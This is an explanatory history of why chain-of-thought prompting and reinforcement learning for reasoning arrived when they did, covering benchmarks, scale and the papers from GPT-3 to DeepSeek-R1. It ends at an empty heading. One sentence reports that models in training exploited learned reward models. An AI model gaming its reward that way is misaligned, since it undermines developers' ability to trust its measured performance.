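# Why Reasoning Gains in Language Models Came When They Did

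## The two gains, their dates and the possible causes

A large language model is a computer program that continues text. In 2021 such programs failed most grade-school word problems; by 2026 the best scored almost perfectly on an exam for the strongest high-school mathematicians in the United States. Two changes stand out. In January 2022, *Chain-of-Thought Prompting Elicits Reasoning in Large Language Models* (Wei, Wang and colleagues, 2022) described how to get models to write out intermediate steps before answering. In September 2024, OpenAI's *Learning to reason with LLMs* (2024) introduced o1, a model that had learned by trial and error to write long and useful intermediate steps. Four months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek published how it had trained a comparable model in *DeepSeek-R1* (2025). Both ideas look simple in hindsight, so why did each arrive when it did, and could bigger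 models, different training text, better engineering or just more interest have brought it sooner?

### Language models, chains of thought and rewards

A language model takes in text as a sequence of tokens (words or pieces of words) and assigns a probability to every possible next token. Its behaviour depends on its parameters, the adjustable numbers inside it. Pretraining sets these numbers by making the model predict the next token over a very large body of text. For a text $x_1, \dots, x_T$, it adjusts the parameters $\theta$ to raise

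$$\sum_{t=1}^{T} \log p_\theta(x_t \mid x_1, \dots, x_{t-1}).$$

*Language Models are Few-Shot Learners* (Brown, Mann and colleagues, 2020) presented GPT-3, which had 175 billion parameters and was trained on 300 billion tokens. It was a base model, meaning one that has not yet been trained to follow instructions or earn rewards.

A base model only continues text, so users get an answer by writing a prompt whose natural continuation is the answer. Brown and colleagues found that GPT-3 did better when the prompt also included solved examples of the task, typically 10 to 100. This "few-shot" prompting doesn't change the model's parameters, unlike the older approach, fine-tuning, which trains the model further on examples of the task, usually thousands.

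Wei and colleagues gave a language model a problem about a cafeteria that had 23 apples, used 20 for lunch and bought 6 more. The prompts differed only in the solved example they included. When the example went straight from question to answer, the model answered 27. When the example showed its arithmetic first, the model wrote that 23 − 20 = 3 and 3 + 6 = 9, and answered 9. This intermediate text is called a chain of thought. It helps partly because each token the model writes becomes input for the next one, so the 3 is already in the model's input when it has to add 6.

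The second gain did involve changing the parameters. Reinforcement learning (RL) samples a model's own outputs and makes the rewarded ones more likely. For the apple problem, a short program can compute the reward: it extracts the final number from the response and returns 1 if the number is 9 and 0 otherwise. For computer code, the program runs unit tests. A reward that comes from such a check rather than from a learned judge is called a verifiable reward. Lambert's textbook chapter *Reasoning and Inference-Time Scaling* describes the training as a loop: sample several answers to many questions, shift the parameters towards the correct answers, and repeat with the same questions. Training makes a chain of thought more probable when it leads to a correct answer, so nobody has to write example solutions.

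The result is a reasoning model, which writes a long chain of thought before it answers and so uses more test-time compute (computation spent while answering). OpenAI reported that o1's accuracy rose steadily with more RL and with more test-time compute.

### How to measure the gains

Three sets of mathematics problems recur in this history. The easiest is GSM8K, a collection of 8,500 grade-school word problems that take two to eight steps to solve. *Training Verifiers to Solve Math Word Problems* (Cobbe, Kosaraju and colleagues, 2021) introduced it. In one problem, Beth bakes four batches of two dozen cookies and 16 people share them equally (each gets six). Cobbe and colleagues judged that a bright middle-school student should be able to solve every problem.

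MATH is much harder. *Measuring Mathematical Problem Solving With the MATH Dataset* (Hendrycks, Burns and colleagues, 2021) presents 12,500 problems from high-school competitions, graded by difficulty from level 1 to level 5. Six university students each attempted 20 of the problems. The one who disliked mathematics got 40 percent, and a three-time gold medallist at the International Mathematical Olympiad got 90 percent. The best language model tested got 6.9 percent.

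The American Invitational Mathematics Examination (AIME) is a contest run by the Mathematical Association of America (MAA), which invites roughly the top 2.5 to 5 percent of scorers from two earlier exams. Contestants have three hours to answer 15 questions. Every answer is a whole number from 0 to 999, so automatic checking is trivial and lucky guesses are rare. Each question is worth almost seven percentage points of a sitting, so a small difference between two models on AIME means very little.

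By September 2024, OpenAI considered GSM8K and MATH too easy to tell the best models apart. Vals AI has also retired AIME, where the top score on its leaderboard was 98.13 percent in April 2026. All three tests are still good for dating the earlier gains.

A score also depends on how many attempts count. Pass@1 is ordinary accuracy, with one sampled answer per problem. Pass@k is the share of problems for which at least one of k sampled answers is correct. The difference can be large. Chen, Tworek and colleagues (2021), in *Evaluating Large Language Models Trained on Code*, tested Codex, a GPT model fine-tuned on public code, on 164 programming problems. It solved 28.8 percent with one sample and 70.2 percent with 100. To estimate pass@k they drew $n \ge k$ samples for each problem, counted the number $c$ that passed the tests, and averaged this quantity over the problems:

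$$1 - \binom{n-c}{k} \Big/ \binom{n}{k}$$

With 10 samples of which 2 are correct, that gives 0.20 for k = 1 and about 0.78 for k = 5.

Pass@k overstates how well a model performs in ordinary use, where nobody picks the one good answer out of a hundred. It still matters for the timing question, because RL can only reinforce correct answers that the model actually produces. DeepSeek drew 16 samples per question. With that many samples, a model that is right one time in ten will produce at least one correct answer about 81 percent of the time, while a model that is right one time in a thousand will do so less than 2 percent of the time, leaving RL almost nothing to reinforce.

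### The dates and the two intervals

| Date | Event | Months since the previous event |
|---|---|---|
| June 2020 | OpenAI opens GPT-3 to outside users (the paper appeared in May) | – |
| January 2022 | Wei and colleagues publish chain-of-thought prompting | 19 |
| September 2024 | OpenAI releases an early version of o1 | 32 |
| January 2025 | DeepSeek publishes DeepSeek-R1 | 4 |

The first interval to explain, from the opening of OpenAI's private beta on June 11, 2020, to the chain-of-thought paper, is about 19 months. It starts with access to the model because a prompting technique requires nothing else. OpenAI (2020) told users in the beta announcement that they could "program" the model by showing it a few examples. The second interval, from the chain-of-thought paper to o1, is about 32 months.

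Both figures are rough, because publication comes some time after discovery and the starting point of the second interval is open to dispute. The research group Epoch AI notes that the original GPT-4, released in March 2023, gained little when users simply asked it to think for longer. If RL needed a base model at least that good, the second interval would start in March 2023, leaving only 18 months to explain.

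Chain-of-thought prompting more than doubled the GSM8K scores of the largest models that Wei and colleagues tested. OpenAI's earlier model GPT-4o had a pass@1 of 9.3 percent on the 2024 AIME and 60.3 percent on MATH, while o1 had 74.4 and 94.8 percent. But the two models may differ in more than the RL. DeepSeek's comparison isolates the effect of RL better because it follows a single base model through training. RL alone raised that model's score on the 2024 AIME from 15.6 to 77.9 percent. RL was therefore enough for a base model from late 2024, but this result doesn't show whether it would have been enough for one from 2022.

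### Five candidate causes

Growth in model size, the most obvious possible cause, does not explain the gains by itself. In 2021 both benchmark teams extrapolated from the models they had. Cobbe and colleagues estimated that fine-tuning would need a model of $10^{16}$ parameters, some 57,000 times the size of GPT-3, to reach 80 percent on GSM8K. Hendrycks and colleagues estimated that reaching 40 percent on MATH would take $10^{35}$ parameters, which they called impractical. Models passed both scores at far smaller sizes, so something other than size must have contributed. Size may still matter as a threshold, with the new methods working only on models above a certain size. Wei and colleagues saw gains only at around 100 billion parameters. If the threshold is real, small models should fail whatever text they were pretrained on. A small model that gains just as much, without learning from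 a larger model's outputs, would be evidence against the threshold.

Training data changed along with size. Developers added mid-training, a late stage of pretraining on selected text that is often heavy in mathematics, code and worked solutions. In an early sign that this could matter a lot, Hendrycks and colleagues found that extra pretraining on mathematics problems and solutions let a model with 0.1 billion parameters match a fine-tuned one 130 times larger. Gains could also come from contamination, the presence of test problems or other models' solutions in the training text. Epoch AI suspects that the non-reasoning version of Grok-3 scored well on AIME because it was trained on reasoning models' outputs. Researchers could test the effect of pretraining text by applying the same RL to two models of equal size that were pretrained on different text. If only one improves, the text is the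 cause. If a model whose text predates 2022 improves as much as a recent one, data does not explain the delay. A gain caused by contamination would shrink on problems written after the developers collected their text.

The case that the learning method caused the gains is weaker than the excitement around o1 might suggest. Lambert describes updating a model according to whether its answer is correct as "almost the textbook definition of reinforcement learning", and says the novelty is mostly in doing so without damaging the model's general abilities. A method can still matter because of what it leaves out. Earlier attempts used Monte Carlo tree search, which explores branching partial solutions much as Go programs explore moves, and by Epoch AI's account they had only modest success. DeepSeek avoided learned reward models for reasoning tasks because models in training found ways to exploit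 them. Establishing the method as the cause would require a 2024 algorithm to succeed where an older one fails, on the same base model and with the same compute. If PPO, a standard RL algorithm from 2017, does about as well, the lack of a newer algorithm was not what delayed the gains.

Then there is engineering, by which I mean nothing grander than whether the training would run.

GPT-3 could handle 2,048 tokens at a time, including the prompt. DeepSeek eventually allowed its model up to 65,536 tokens for one answer, 32 times as many, and Lambert calls long-context models a prerequisite for advanced reasoning. *The Rise of Reasoning Models*, a lecture from the same RLHF Book project, lists more manageable stability among the reasons RL works now. An attempt from 2022 or 2023 that kept improving until it crashed or ran out of memory would be good evidence for this cause, while large gains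 from short chains of thought on hardware of that period would be evidence against it. Money looks like a lesser obstacle. Epoch AI cites an estimate of about $1 million for the RL phase of R1, whereas leading labs often spend tens of millions on pretraining one model. That estimate omits the cost of any failed runs.

Finally, researchers may have had everything they needed but been busy with something else. If so, there should be promising results that few people followed up, then a rush of successes once one team had succeeded. The rush did happen. Lambert lists about two dozen reasoning projects from 2025 alone. But it is weaker evidence than it looks, because strong base models may have become common at the same time and DeepSeek had given everyone a recipe to follow. The best evidence against inattention would be a team with ample people and compute that tried hard, early, and failed.

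These causes also reinforce one another. A lab that expects little from RL will not build the systems to run it at scale, and its small, unstable runs will then confirm that expectation.

### Two senses of "sooner"

The claim that a gain "could have come sooner" may mean that an earlier gain was possible, in that the method would have worked with the models, text and hardware of an earlier date if someone had tried it. Experiments on old models can help test this. The claim may instead mean that an earlier gain was likely, because what people knew at that date gave someone good reason to try the method and keep going. Judging that requires papers, dates and testimony.

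Chain-of-thought prompting shows how the two can come apart. It takes no training, only a few extra sentences in a prompt, and anyone in the June 2020 beta could have typed them. On its face, then, the gain was possible 19 months early. (One reservation: the GPT-3 versions that Wei and colleagues tested were later ones, which they presumed to have had further training to follow instructions. The 2020 original may have responded less well.)

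Users of the 2020 model could have prompted it to write out intermediate steps, but it is less clear that anyone was likely to try. In March 2021, Hendrycks and colleagues reported that having models write out a solution before the answer lowered accuracy on MATH, which was a sensible reason to put the effort elsewhere. Seven months later, Cobbe and colleagues reported that writing out steps helped on the easier GSM8K problems, where the accuracy of a fine-tuned model with 6 billion parameters fell from 20.6 to 5.2 percent when it had to answer without them. The reasons for trying the idea were therefore much stronger by October 2021.

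With RL, the mismatch may be reversed. According to Epoch AI, researchers had long suspected that applying RL to language models could be the key to much stronger reasoning. If that recollection is right, researchers had the idea well before o1 and spent the 32 months finding a model, a training set-up or the persistence to make it work.

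## The record of step-by-step prompting, 2017 to 2022

Researchers had neural networks writing out solutions to mathematics problems years before January 2022, and hobbyists had GPT-3 doing the same within weeks of its release, but careful measurement took much longer. Whether the delay mattered depends mostly on how the 2020 version of GPT-3 would have scored with worked examples in its prompt. Nobody published that score at the time, but two teams ran the test in 2022 and found that the 2020 model already showed a good part of the gain.

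### Solutions as training material

*Program Induction by Rationale Generation* (Wang Ling, Dani Yogatama and colleagues, 2017) introduced AQuA, a collection of about 100,000 multiple-choice algebra problems, each with a written explanation of the answer. One problem asks how many keystrokes it takes to type the numbers from 1 to 500. According to the explanation, the 9 one-digit numbers, 90 two-digit numbers and 401 three-digit numbers take 9 + 180 + 1,203 = 1,392 keystrokes. Ling and colleagues trained a network from scratch to produce explanations like this before giving an answer.

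That is most of the idea behind chain-of-thought prompting, nearly five years early. But AQuA was a poor test of its usefulness. Cobbe and colleagues complained that many of the problems follow the same templates and that nobody had checked the explanations properly. The problems are also hard for language models. When Wei and colleagues tried chain-of-thought prompting on AQuA in 2022 with LaMDA, a Google model with 137 billion parameters, accuracy fell from 25.5 to 20.6 percent, close to the 20 percent expected from guessing among five options. PaLM, a later Google model with 540 billion parameters, reached only 35.8 percent. A network from 2017 was unlikely to produce a dramatic result on them.

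Training a model to produce intermediate steps was also expensive, because someone had to write thousands of good explanations. Wei and colleagues gave this cost as a main reason for trying prompts instead.

### A discovery in a text adventure

GPT-3 removed that expense, because a user could show it a pattern without training it. Early beta users and players of AI Dungeon, a text-adventure game that offered GPT-3 under the name "Dragon", discovered that it could answer better when prompted to work step by step. *NN Inner Monologue* (2021), by the independent writer Gwern, dates the discovery to July 2020, a month after OpenAI opened its beta. The model failed most simple multiplication problems when players asked for the answer outright. They could get a correct answer by writing a fictional dialogue in which a character worked through the problem step by step.

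Gwern's *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* of sources lists seven items from 2020. They include 4chan threads in which the arithmetic is done by fictional characters, either Holo, a wolf deity from a Japanese novel series, or Lilly, from the visual novel *Katawa Shoujo*. Only one of the seven titles includes a score, 69 percent on part of Word in Context, which tests whether a word has the same meaning in two sentences. Random guessing would score 50 percent.

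Screenshots are weak evidence of how well the trick worked. Players posted their successes, AI Dungeon let them retry bad replies, and they could do some of the reasoning themselves by asking the right next question. The original GPT-3 later solved 3.3 percent of simple word problems without steps and 19 percent with them, so it still failed about four times in five. If a model had those odds on each attempt at a problem, a player who made five independent attempts would see at least one correct answer about 15 percent of the time without steps and 65 percent with them, a difference that is easy to notice.

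The idea reached an academic paper by February 2021, when Laria Reynolds and Kyle McDonell published *Prompt Programming for Large Language Models*. They gave GPT-3 a simple arithmetic problem followed by the sentence "Let's solve this problem by splitting it into steps". They showed that this could work but did not measure how often. Kojima, Gu and colleagues measured it fifteen months later in *Large Language Models are Zero-Shot Reasoners* (2022), using MultiArith, a set of 600 short word problems from 2015 that need more than one calculation. In one problem, Adam buys 13 tickets at 9 dollars each and has 4 left after riding the ferris wheel, and the model has to work out how much the ride cost. With a newer version of GPT-3, Reynolds and McDonell's sentence raised accuracy from 17.7 to 72.2 percent. Kojima and colleagues' "Let's think step by step", which became famous, raised it to 78.7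 percent.

So a prompt nearly as good as the famous one was in print almost a year before Wei and colleagues' paper. But the newer GPT-3 wasn't available then, and the same prompt would probably have been much less help to the model Reynolds and McDonell used.

### Mixed results in 2021

A month after that paper, Hendrycks and colleagues reported a discouraging result on MATH, a set of competition problems. They gave GPT-2, a 1.5-billion-parameter predecessor of GPT-3 from 2019, extra pretraining on mathematics. They then fine-tuned it on an equal mix of bare answers and full solutions so that it could produce either on request. The model got 6.9 percent of the problems right when it gave only an answer and 5.3 percent when it wrote a solution first. The researchers suspected a "snowballing effect", in which an early mistake derails everything the model writes after it.

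This was a fair test of a small model, though the search settings differed slightly between the two conditions, which may account for some of the gap. But Hendrycks and colleagues did not test the largest GPT-3 in the same way. They prompted it with eight problems and their final answers, leaving out the solutions "due to space", and limited its output to 20 tokens. It scored 5.2 percent, less than a GPT-2 model more than a hundred times smaller. Fewer examples would have left room for solutions, and later results suggest that fewer would have been enough. Kojima and colleagues found that the newer GPT-3 scored 84.8 percent on MultiArith with two worked examples and 93.0 percent with eight.

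Hendrycks and colleagues still expected that writing out solutions could raise accuracy once the steps a model wrote no longer led it to wrong answers. They also found that training on solutions already helped a little, even when the model gave only an answer. The evidence in March 2021 suggested that steps didn't yet help small models on very hard problems, but a hasty reader would have concluded that steps don't help at all.

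The evidence in favour of written steps appeared in October 2021, but it was easy to miss because Cobbe and colleagues wrote mainly about verifiers, models that they trained to pick the best of 100 sampled solutions. With a verifier, GPT-3's accuracy on GSM8K, a set of grade-school word problems, rose from 33 to 55 percent. Only two sentences in their methods section report that a small model's accuracy fell by a factor of four when it had to answer without written steps. That comparison somewhat overstates the benefit of the steps. The models had a calculator that took over whenever they began a marked calculation inside a solution, and a model that goes straight to the answer presumably has nothing to use it on. But the calculator probably doesn't explain the whole drop. When Wei and colleagues later added one to LaMDA's chains of thought, accuracy on GSM8K rose only from 14.8 to 19.5 percent.

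Maxwell Nye and colleagues came closest to chain-of-thought prompting in late 2021 with *Show Your Work*. They had language models work out mathematical expressions and the results of Python programs by writing intermediate results on a "scratchpad". They mostly fine-tuned their models but also tried putting a few examples in the prompt, which, according to Kojima and colleagues, worked less well. Maarten Bosma, one of Nye's co-authors, also co-authored the chain-of-thought paper that followed about two months later. The small remaining step was to replace programs and formulas with ordinary word problems and rely on the prompt alone.

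### January 2022

Wei and colleagues wrote eight short word problems with worked solutions and, without tuning the wording, put the same eight in front of nearly every arithmetic question. In the first version of their paper, LaMDA's accuracy rose from 7.6 to 45.0 percent on MultiArith and from 6.3 to 14.8 percent on GSM8K.

Several of their checks help show how easily someone else could have found this. Two other authors wrote their own solutions to the eight problems, seeing no need for a special style, and both sets beat the ordinary prompt by a wide margin. Examples that the team drew at random from GSM8K also beat it by a wide margin. A competent person who tried the idea on arithmetic with a large enough model would very probably have seen it work. The idea was less dependable on other tasks. When the task was to reverse a list of five items, two of the authors failed to write a working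 prompt, while a third wrote one that solved it perfectly.

The checks also ruled out some simpler explanations. Writing a row of dots in place of the reasoning gives LaMDA more computation but no intermediate results, and it didn't improve LaMDA's performance on these two sets. Putting the reasoning after the answer or writing only an equation didn't help either.

### How firm was the 100-billion threshold?

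Wei and colleagues wrote that models below about 100 billion parameters produced "fluent but illogical" chains of thought that lowered accuracy. If that limit is real, GPT-3 was the first widely available model on which anyone could have discovered that step-by-step prompting helps. The scores in their published appendix support a looser limit.

| Model | Parameters (billions) | GSM8K, answer only | GSM8K, with steps | MultiArith, answer only | MultiArith, with steps |
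|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| LaMDA | 8 | 3.2 | 1.6 | 5.2 | 2.4 |
| LaMDA | 68 | 5.7 | 8.2 | 8.7 | 32.4 |
| LaMDA | 137 | 6.5 | 14.3 | 7.6 | 44.9 |
| GPT-3 (later version) | 6.7 | 4.0 | 2.4 | 4.5 | 2.8 |
| GPT-3 (later version) | 175 | 15.6 | 46.9 | 33.8 | 91.7 |
| PaLM | 8 | 4.9 | 4.1 | 4.2 | 15.8 |
| PaLM | 62 | 9.6 | 29.9 | 7.3 | 73.7 |
| PaLM | 540 | 17.9 | 56.9 | 42.2 | 94.7 |

Below 10 billion parameters the steps usually lowered scores, much as Hendrycks and colleagues had found. But they tripled PaLM's GSM8K score at 62 billion, and on the easier MultiArith problems they already helped PaLM at 8 billion. PaLM at 62 billion also beat LaMDA at 137 billion on both sets. Size clearly matters within each family of models, but the size at which steps start to help depends on the problems and on how the developers trained the model.

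Nothing sudden has to happen inside a model to produce a threshold like this. Gwern offers a toy model. If a solution takes $n$ steps, the model gets each one right with probability $p$, and a wrong step ruins everything after it, then the whole solution is right with probability

$$p^n.$$

On a five-step problem, raising the accuracy of each step, $p$, from 50 to 60 percent lifts final-answer accuracy from 3 to 8 percent, which is hard to see on a benchmark. Raising $p$ from 80 to 95 percent lifts final-answer accuracy from 33 to 77 percent. Steady progress on single steps therefore looks like a jump in final-answer accuracy.

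The same formula shows why the negative result of 2021 was reasonable. GPT-2 could get 6.9 percent of MATH by answering directly. To do better with a five-step solution, it would have needed to get each step right more than about 59 percent of the time, and with ten steps, about 77 percent. It was probably much less accurate than that. When Hendrycks and colleagues gave a 0.7-billion-parameter GPT-2 model the correct solution to each problem with only the final answer missing, it got just 40 percent of the answers right.

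The toy model is crude, since steps differ in difficulty and models sometimes recover from a mistake, but it fits fairly well with what Wei and colleagues found when they read the chains. Of 50 wrong answers from LaMDA, 46 percent came from chains that were nearly correct, with a miscalculation, a misplaced number or one missing step. Scaling PaLM from 62 to 540 billion parameters fixed many of the missing steps and misunderstandings in its chains.

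### What the GPT-3 of 2020 could do

The large GPT-3 model in the published chain-of-thought paper is text-davinci-002, a later version that OpenAI had presumably trained to follow instructions, so the paper doesn't show how the original GPT-3 would have done. Kojima and colleagues also used text-davinci-002 for most of their experiments, and noted that its fine-tuning data ran up to June 2021, which means nobody could have used it in 2020.

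The first version of the paper, from January 28, 2022, is more helpful. In it, Wei and colleagues tested a model they called "GPT-3 davinci", OpenAI's name for the original GPT-3, and reported results comparable to LaMDA's. They may have used the name loosely. But Kojima and colleagues, who listed davinci separately as the original GPT-3, tested it on MultiArith in the spring of 2022, and it scored 44.3 percent, almost as high as LaMDA.

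| Prompt | Original GPT-3 (davinci) | text-davinci-001 | text-davinci-002 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Question only | 3.3 | 8.0 | 17.7 |
| Eight examples with bare answers | 8.1 | 14.0 | 33.7 |
| "Let's think step by step" | 19.0 | 47.8 | 78.7 |
| Eight examples with worked steps | 44.3 | 36.8 | 93.0 |

Eight worked examples raised the original model's score from about 49 to about 266 of the 600 problems. This result comes from a single run and assumes that OpenAI had not changed the model behind the name since 2020, but the effect is far too large to be noise. Someone with access to the beta could have run this experiment in June 2020 and found a fivefold improvement. MultiArith was already five years old, Wei and colleagues' eight examples fit into 1,024 tokens (half of what GPT-3 accepted), and Kojima and colleagues capped each reply at 128 tokens.

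LaMDA and PaLM strengthen the case. Neither had OpenAI's later training, and both improved a great deal with step-by-step prompting. LaMDA is the better comparison for the GPT-3 of 2020 because it was similar in size and started from a similarly low score.

The claim that step-by-step prompting was available but unused in GPT-3 from 2020 is largely right, but the gains were smaller than those that drew attention in 2022. On MultiArith, the original GPT-3 gained 36 points and text-davinci-002 gained 59. On GSM8K, if the original did about as well as LaMDA, it gained about 8 points and solved roughly one problem in seven, while text-davinci-002 gained 31 and solved nearly half. A 2020 paper would have reported a striking effect on easy problems and a modest one on harder problems, from a model that still got most answers wrong. It would surely have drawn follow-up work, but I doubt it would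 have looked like the beginning of reasoning models.

The table also shows that examples and instructions aren't interchangeable. The original model did better than text-davinci-001 when it had worked examples to copy, and much worse when it had only a sentence asking for steps. That makes sense if OpenAI's extra training taught the models to act on requests. It also explains why the discovery of 2020 took the form of a dialogue. A base model continues text, so it could continue a scene in which a character was already working through a sum.

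The reason text-davinci-002 was so much better than its predecessors is less clear. Yao Fu, Hao Peng and Tushar Khot (2022), in *How does GPT Obtain its Ability?*, suggested that training on computer code was the likely source of chain-of-thought ability. The idea is plausible because code is full of explicit, ordered steps. It also fits one comparison in Wei and colleagues' appendix, where the code model code-davinci-002 reached 63.1 percent on GSM8K with steps, well ahead of text-davinci-002 at 46.9. But the original GPT-3 gained 36 points on MultiArith before OpenAI had put any special effort into code. LaMDA gained as much, and Wei and colleagues described its pretraining text as web documents, dialogue and Wikipedia, which may have included some code but did not centre on it. Code therefore can't have been necessary for a gain, though it may well have made the later one bigger. OpenAI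 also changed several other things between versions, so we can't tell from comparing released models how much of the improvement came from code.

### Why the models did not show their work

GPT-3 didn't write out steps unprompted, even though doing so made it five times as accurate. Gwern speculates that this is because it learned to imitate published text, in which people rarely show their steps. They do the sum in their heads or on scrap paper and publish the result. GPT-3 carries no separate memory from one token to the next, so it has to use its own output as working memory. When it imitates published text and goes straight to the answer, it has to guess because it can't compute the answer in time.

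The scores above are consistent with this. A handful of examples greatly changes the original model's accuracy without teaching it any arithmetic, so the model must already have had the ability but not the habit of using it. But the explanation leaves out the researchers' role. The standard way to test GPT-3 was to show it examples with bare answers, and a model that is good at continuing patterns will then give a bare answer. Kojima and colleagues' baseline prompt ended with the words "The answer (arabic numerals) is", which left no room for reasoning. Hendrycks and colleagues' limit of 20 tokens would have cut off any solution GPT-3 started to write. These were sensible ways to make answers easy to grade, but they made it almost impossible for anyone to notice the ability by accident.

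Limited access to GPT-3 made the trick even harder to discover, because it failed on the models that anyone could download. Kojima and colleagues tried "Let's think step by step" on five of them, from GPT-2 with 1.5 billion parameters to Meta's OPT with 13 billion. None got more than 3.2 percent of MultiArith right, and four of the five did worse with the prompt than without it. An academic who read about the AI Dungeon players in 2021 and tried to reproduce their trick on GPT-J, a free model with 6 billion parameters, would have seen 2.5 percent accuracy and probably given up.

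The gain from step-by-step prompting was possible in 2020, at least on easy problems. It is harder to say how likely anyone was to find it. Someone needed access to GPT-3, a reason to take game players' screenshots seriously, and a willingness to grade answers within paragraphs of text. None of these was rare alone, but the combination apparently was for about a year and a half.

### How small models caught up

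The size threshold applied to prompting, but smaller models could learn to benefit from steps if they were trained on enough examples. Two teams tested GPT-3 models with 6 to 7 billion parameters on GSM8K. In one test, putting worked examples in the prompt lowered accuracy from 4.0 to 2.4 percent. In the other, in 2021, Cobbe and colleagues fine-tuned a model on 7,500 problems with solutions written by people rather than by a larger model. It reached 20.6 percent, compared with 5.2 percent when trained to give only the answers. The calculator accounts for some of that difference.

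The cost of writing examples at first limited training on chains of thought, but large models could soon produce good ones on request. Developers could then sample them in bulk and train smaller models on the results. Gwern described training on such generated text as standard by 2023 and credited it with large gains in capability. The *'inner monologue (AI)' directory* lists *Distilling Step-by-Step!* (Hsieh and colleagues, 2023), which used this method to get small models to outperform larger ones, and a later project that trained a model with only 130 million parameters to reason in text.

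## The record of reinforcement learning for reasoning, 2020 to 2025

Once a model can write its own solutions, an obvious next step is to train it on the correct ones. OpenAI was doing this with formal proofs by September 2020. Researchers at Stanford and Google did it with word problems in March 2022, two months after the chain-of-thought paper, and other teams tried variations until o1 appeared. Most of the gains were modest. The earliest attempts disappointed because the models were weak, but later ones were also limited by short training runs, easy problems and a preference for feedback on every step.

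### Formal proofs, 2020 to 2022

A proof assistant is a program that checks proofs written in a formal language, and it provides an ideal verifiable reward because a proof either passes or fails. In *Generative Language Modeling for Automated Theorem Proving*, Polu and Sutskever (2020) trained a model called GPT-f to write proofs for the proof assistant Metamath. GPT-f worked backwards from the goal. To prove 3 + 2 = 5, for example, it could propose going through 4 + 1, which leaves two smaller goals, 3 + 2 = 4 + 1 and 4 + 1 = 5. The second is the definition of 5. At each open goal, a search program sampled 32 candidate steps from the model, threw out the invalid ones and continued from the most promising of the new goals.

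Polu and Sutskever improved the model by expert iteration. They ran the search on all the training theorems, added the proofs it found to the training data, retrained the model and repeated the process. They also trained the model to predict whether the search would prove a given goal, and used these predictions to guide the next search. After two rounds, the version with 774 million parameters proved 47.2 percent of theorems it had not trained on, up from 42.6 percent. Most of the gain came from the predictions, since adding new proofs alone brought the score to only 43.2 percent. Pretraining helped more than either, since without it the same model proved 31.6 percent before any expert iteration.

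Sampling the proofs for one round took about 20,000 hours of computation on V100 chips. Polu and Sutskever expected further rounds to help but left a procedure that needed less computation to future work.

Polu, Han and colleagues (2022), in *Formal Mathematics Statement Curriculum Learning*, ran eight rounds with a model of the same size. They switched to Lean, a proof assistant whose proofs are typically a tenth as long as Metamath's. The share of theorems from Lean's mathematical library that the model proved in one attempt rose from 56.3 to 62.6 percent. On a set of formalised competition problems, the share rose from 28.5 to 33.6 percent, after the team added 5,600 computer-generated inequalities and 327 hand-translated exercises to the training problems.

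A second loop kept sampling proofs without retraining the model, to separate the effect of learning from that of extra attempts. It proved none of the most difficult class of generated inequalities, whereas expert iteration proved 6 of 800. Training had therefore enabled the model to solve a few problems that more sampling had not.

The full run took about 2,000 days of computation on A100 chips, and the resulting model could rarely chain more than two or three non-trivial steps. Formal mathematics also requires someone to translate every exercise into the formal language. The 327 translated exercises were not enough, and the model proved only 100 of them. Word problems need no translation, and by 2022 GSM8K and MATH supplied about 20,000 of them with answers.

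### Learning from final answers

Zelikman, Wu and colleagues (2022), in *STaR*, applied the same kind of loop to ordinary language:

1. The model sees a few worked examples, then writes a chain of thought and an answer for each training question.
2. Where the answer is wrong, the researchers add the correct answer to the prompt as a hint and have the model write a justification for it.
3. They fine-tune the original model on every chain that ended in the correct answer, leaving out the hints.
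4. They start again with the new model.

Zelikman and colleagues pointed out that this approximates a policy gradient, the basic update in RL. Suppose that the model, with parameters $\theta$, responds to a question $q$ with a chain of thought $c$ and an answer $a$. Let $R$ be 1 if the answer is correct and 0 if it is wrong. The gradient of the model's chance of answering correctly is then an average over its possible responses:

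$$\nabla_\theta \Pr(\text{correct}) = \mathbb{E}\big[R \cdot \nabla_\theta \log p_\theta(c, a \mid q)\big].$$

Incorrect chains of thought contribute nothing to the average because their reward $R$ is 0, and the update makes correct chains more probable. This method applied RL with a verifiable reward to chains of thought two and a half years before o1.

STaR started from GPT-J, a model with 6 billion parameters. On GSM8K, GPT-J scored 3.1 percent with worked examples in its prompt, 5.8 percent after fine-tuning on bare answers and 10.7 percent after STaR. On CommonsenseQA, a multiple-choice test of everyday knowledge, STaR raised its score from 36.6 to 72.5 percent, almost equal to that of a fine-tuned GPT-3 thirty times larger. But GSM8K is the better guide to multi-step reasoning, and its results suggest that paying people to write solutions would still have produced a better small model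 in 2022. Cobbe and colleagues had scored 20.6 percent, about twice STaR's result, by fine-tuning a GPT-3 model of similar size on human solutions.

GPT-J's weakness explains much of this. Even with hints, it solved so few GSM8K problems that fewer than 29 percent of them ever contributed to its training. Zelikman and colleagues found that GPT-2 was too weak to start the loop even on addition. They also gave the model only one attempt per question in each round, always taking the most probable next token. When they tried more random sampling, the model reached more correct answers through bad reasoning, and training on these made it worse. DeepSeek's later success relied on this kind of random sampling, so the lesson from small models in 2022 was misleading.

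A much stronger base model changed the result within eight months. *Solving math word problems with process- and outcome-based feedback* (Uesato, Kushman and colleagues, 2022) describes nearly the same loop, run at DeepMind on a 70-billion-parameter model. The model started with five worked examples in its prompt. In each of five rounds, it generated 96 solutions to each of about 7,100 GSM8K problems and was fine-tuned on the correct ones.

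| Training | Accuracy with one answer | Accuracy with a majority vote of 96 |
|---|---|---|
| None (five worked examples in the prompt) | 45.7 | 58.5 |
| Expert iteration on final answers | 63.6 | 76.5 |
| Fine-tuning on human solutions | 58.9 | 77.7 |

RL that checked the final number worked about as well as training on thousands of human-written solutions. The researchers chose the best of the five rounds by its score on the test problems, which inflates the RL result a little, but by much less than 18 points.

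This is the best evidence from before o1 that RL on final answers already worked on the models of 2022. It also shows how much the base model mattered, since the same method reached only 10.7 percent with GPT-J but 63.6 percent with this model. The result was easy to overlook because RL had only matched fine-tuning on human solutions, and applying it after such fine-tuning raised the majority-vote score by just two points.

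Several other projects stayed close to STaR. *Reasoning Beyond Limits* (2025) describes two of them. V-STaR also learned from wrong solutions, using them to train a verifier, and gained between 4 and 17 percent on mathematics and code. Quiet-STaR had a model write a hidden thought at each token. Lambert attributes the difference from R1 to methods that didn't scale as far, or that improved mathematics at the expense of other abilities.

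### The turn to judging steps

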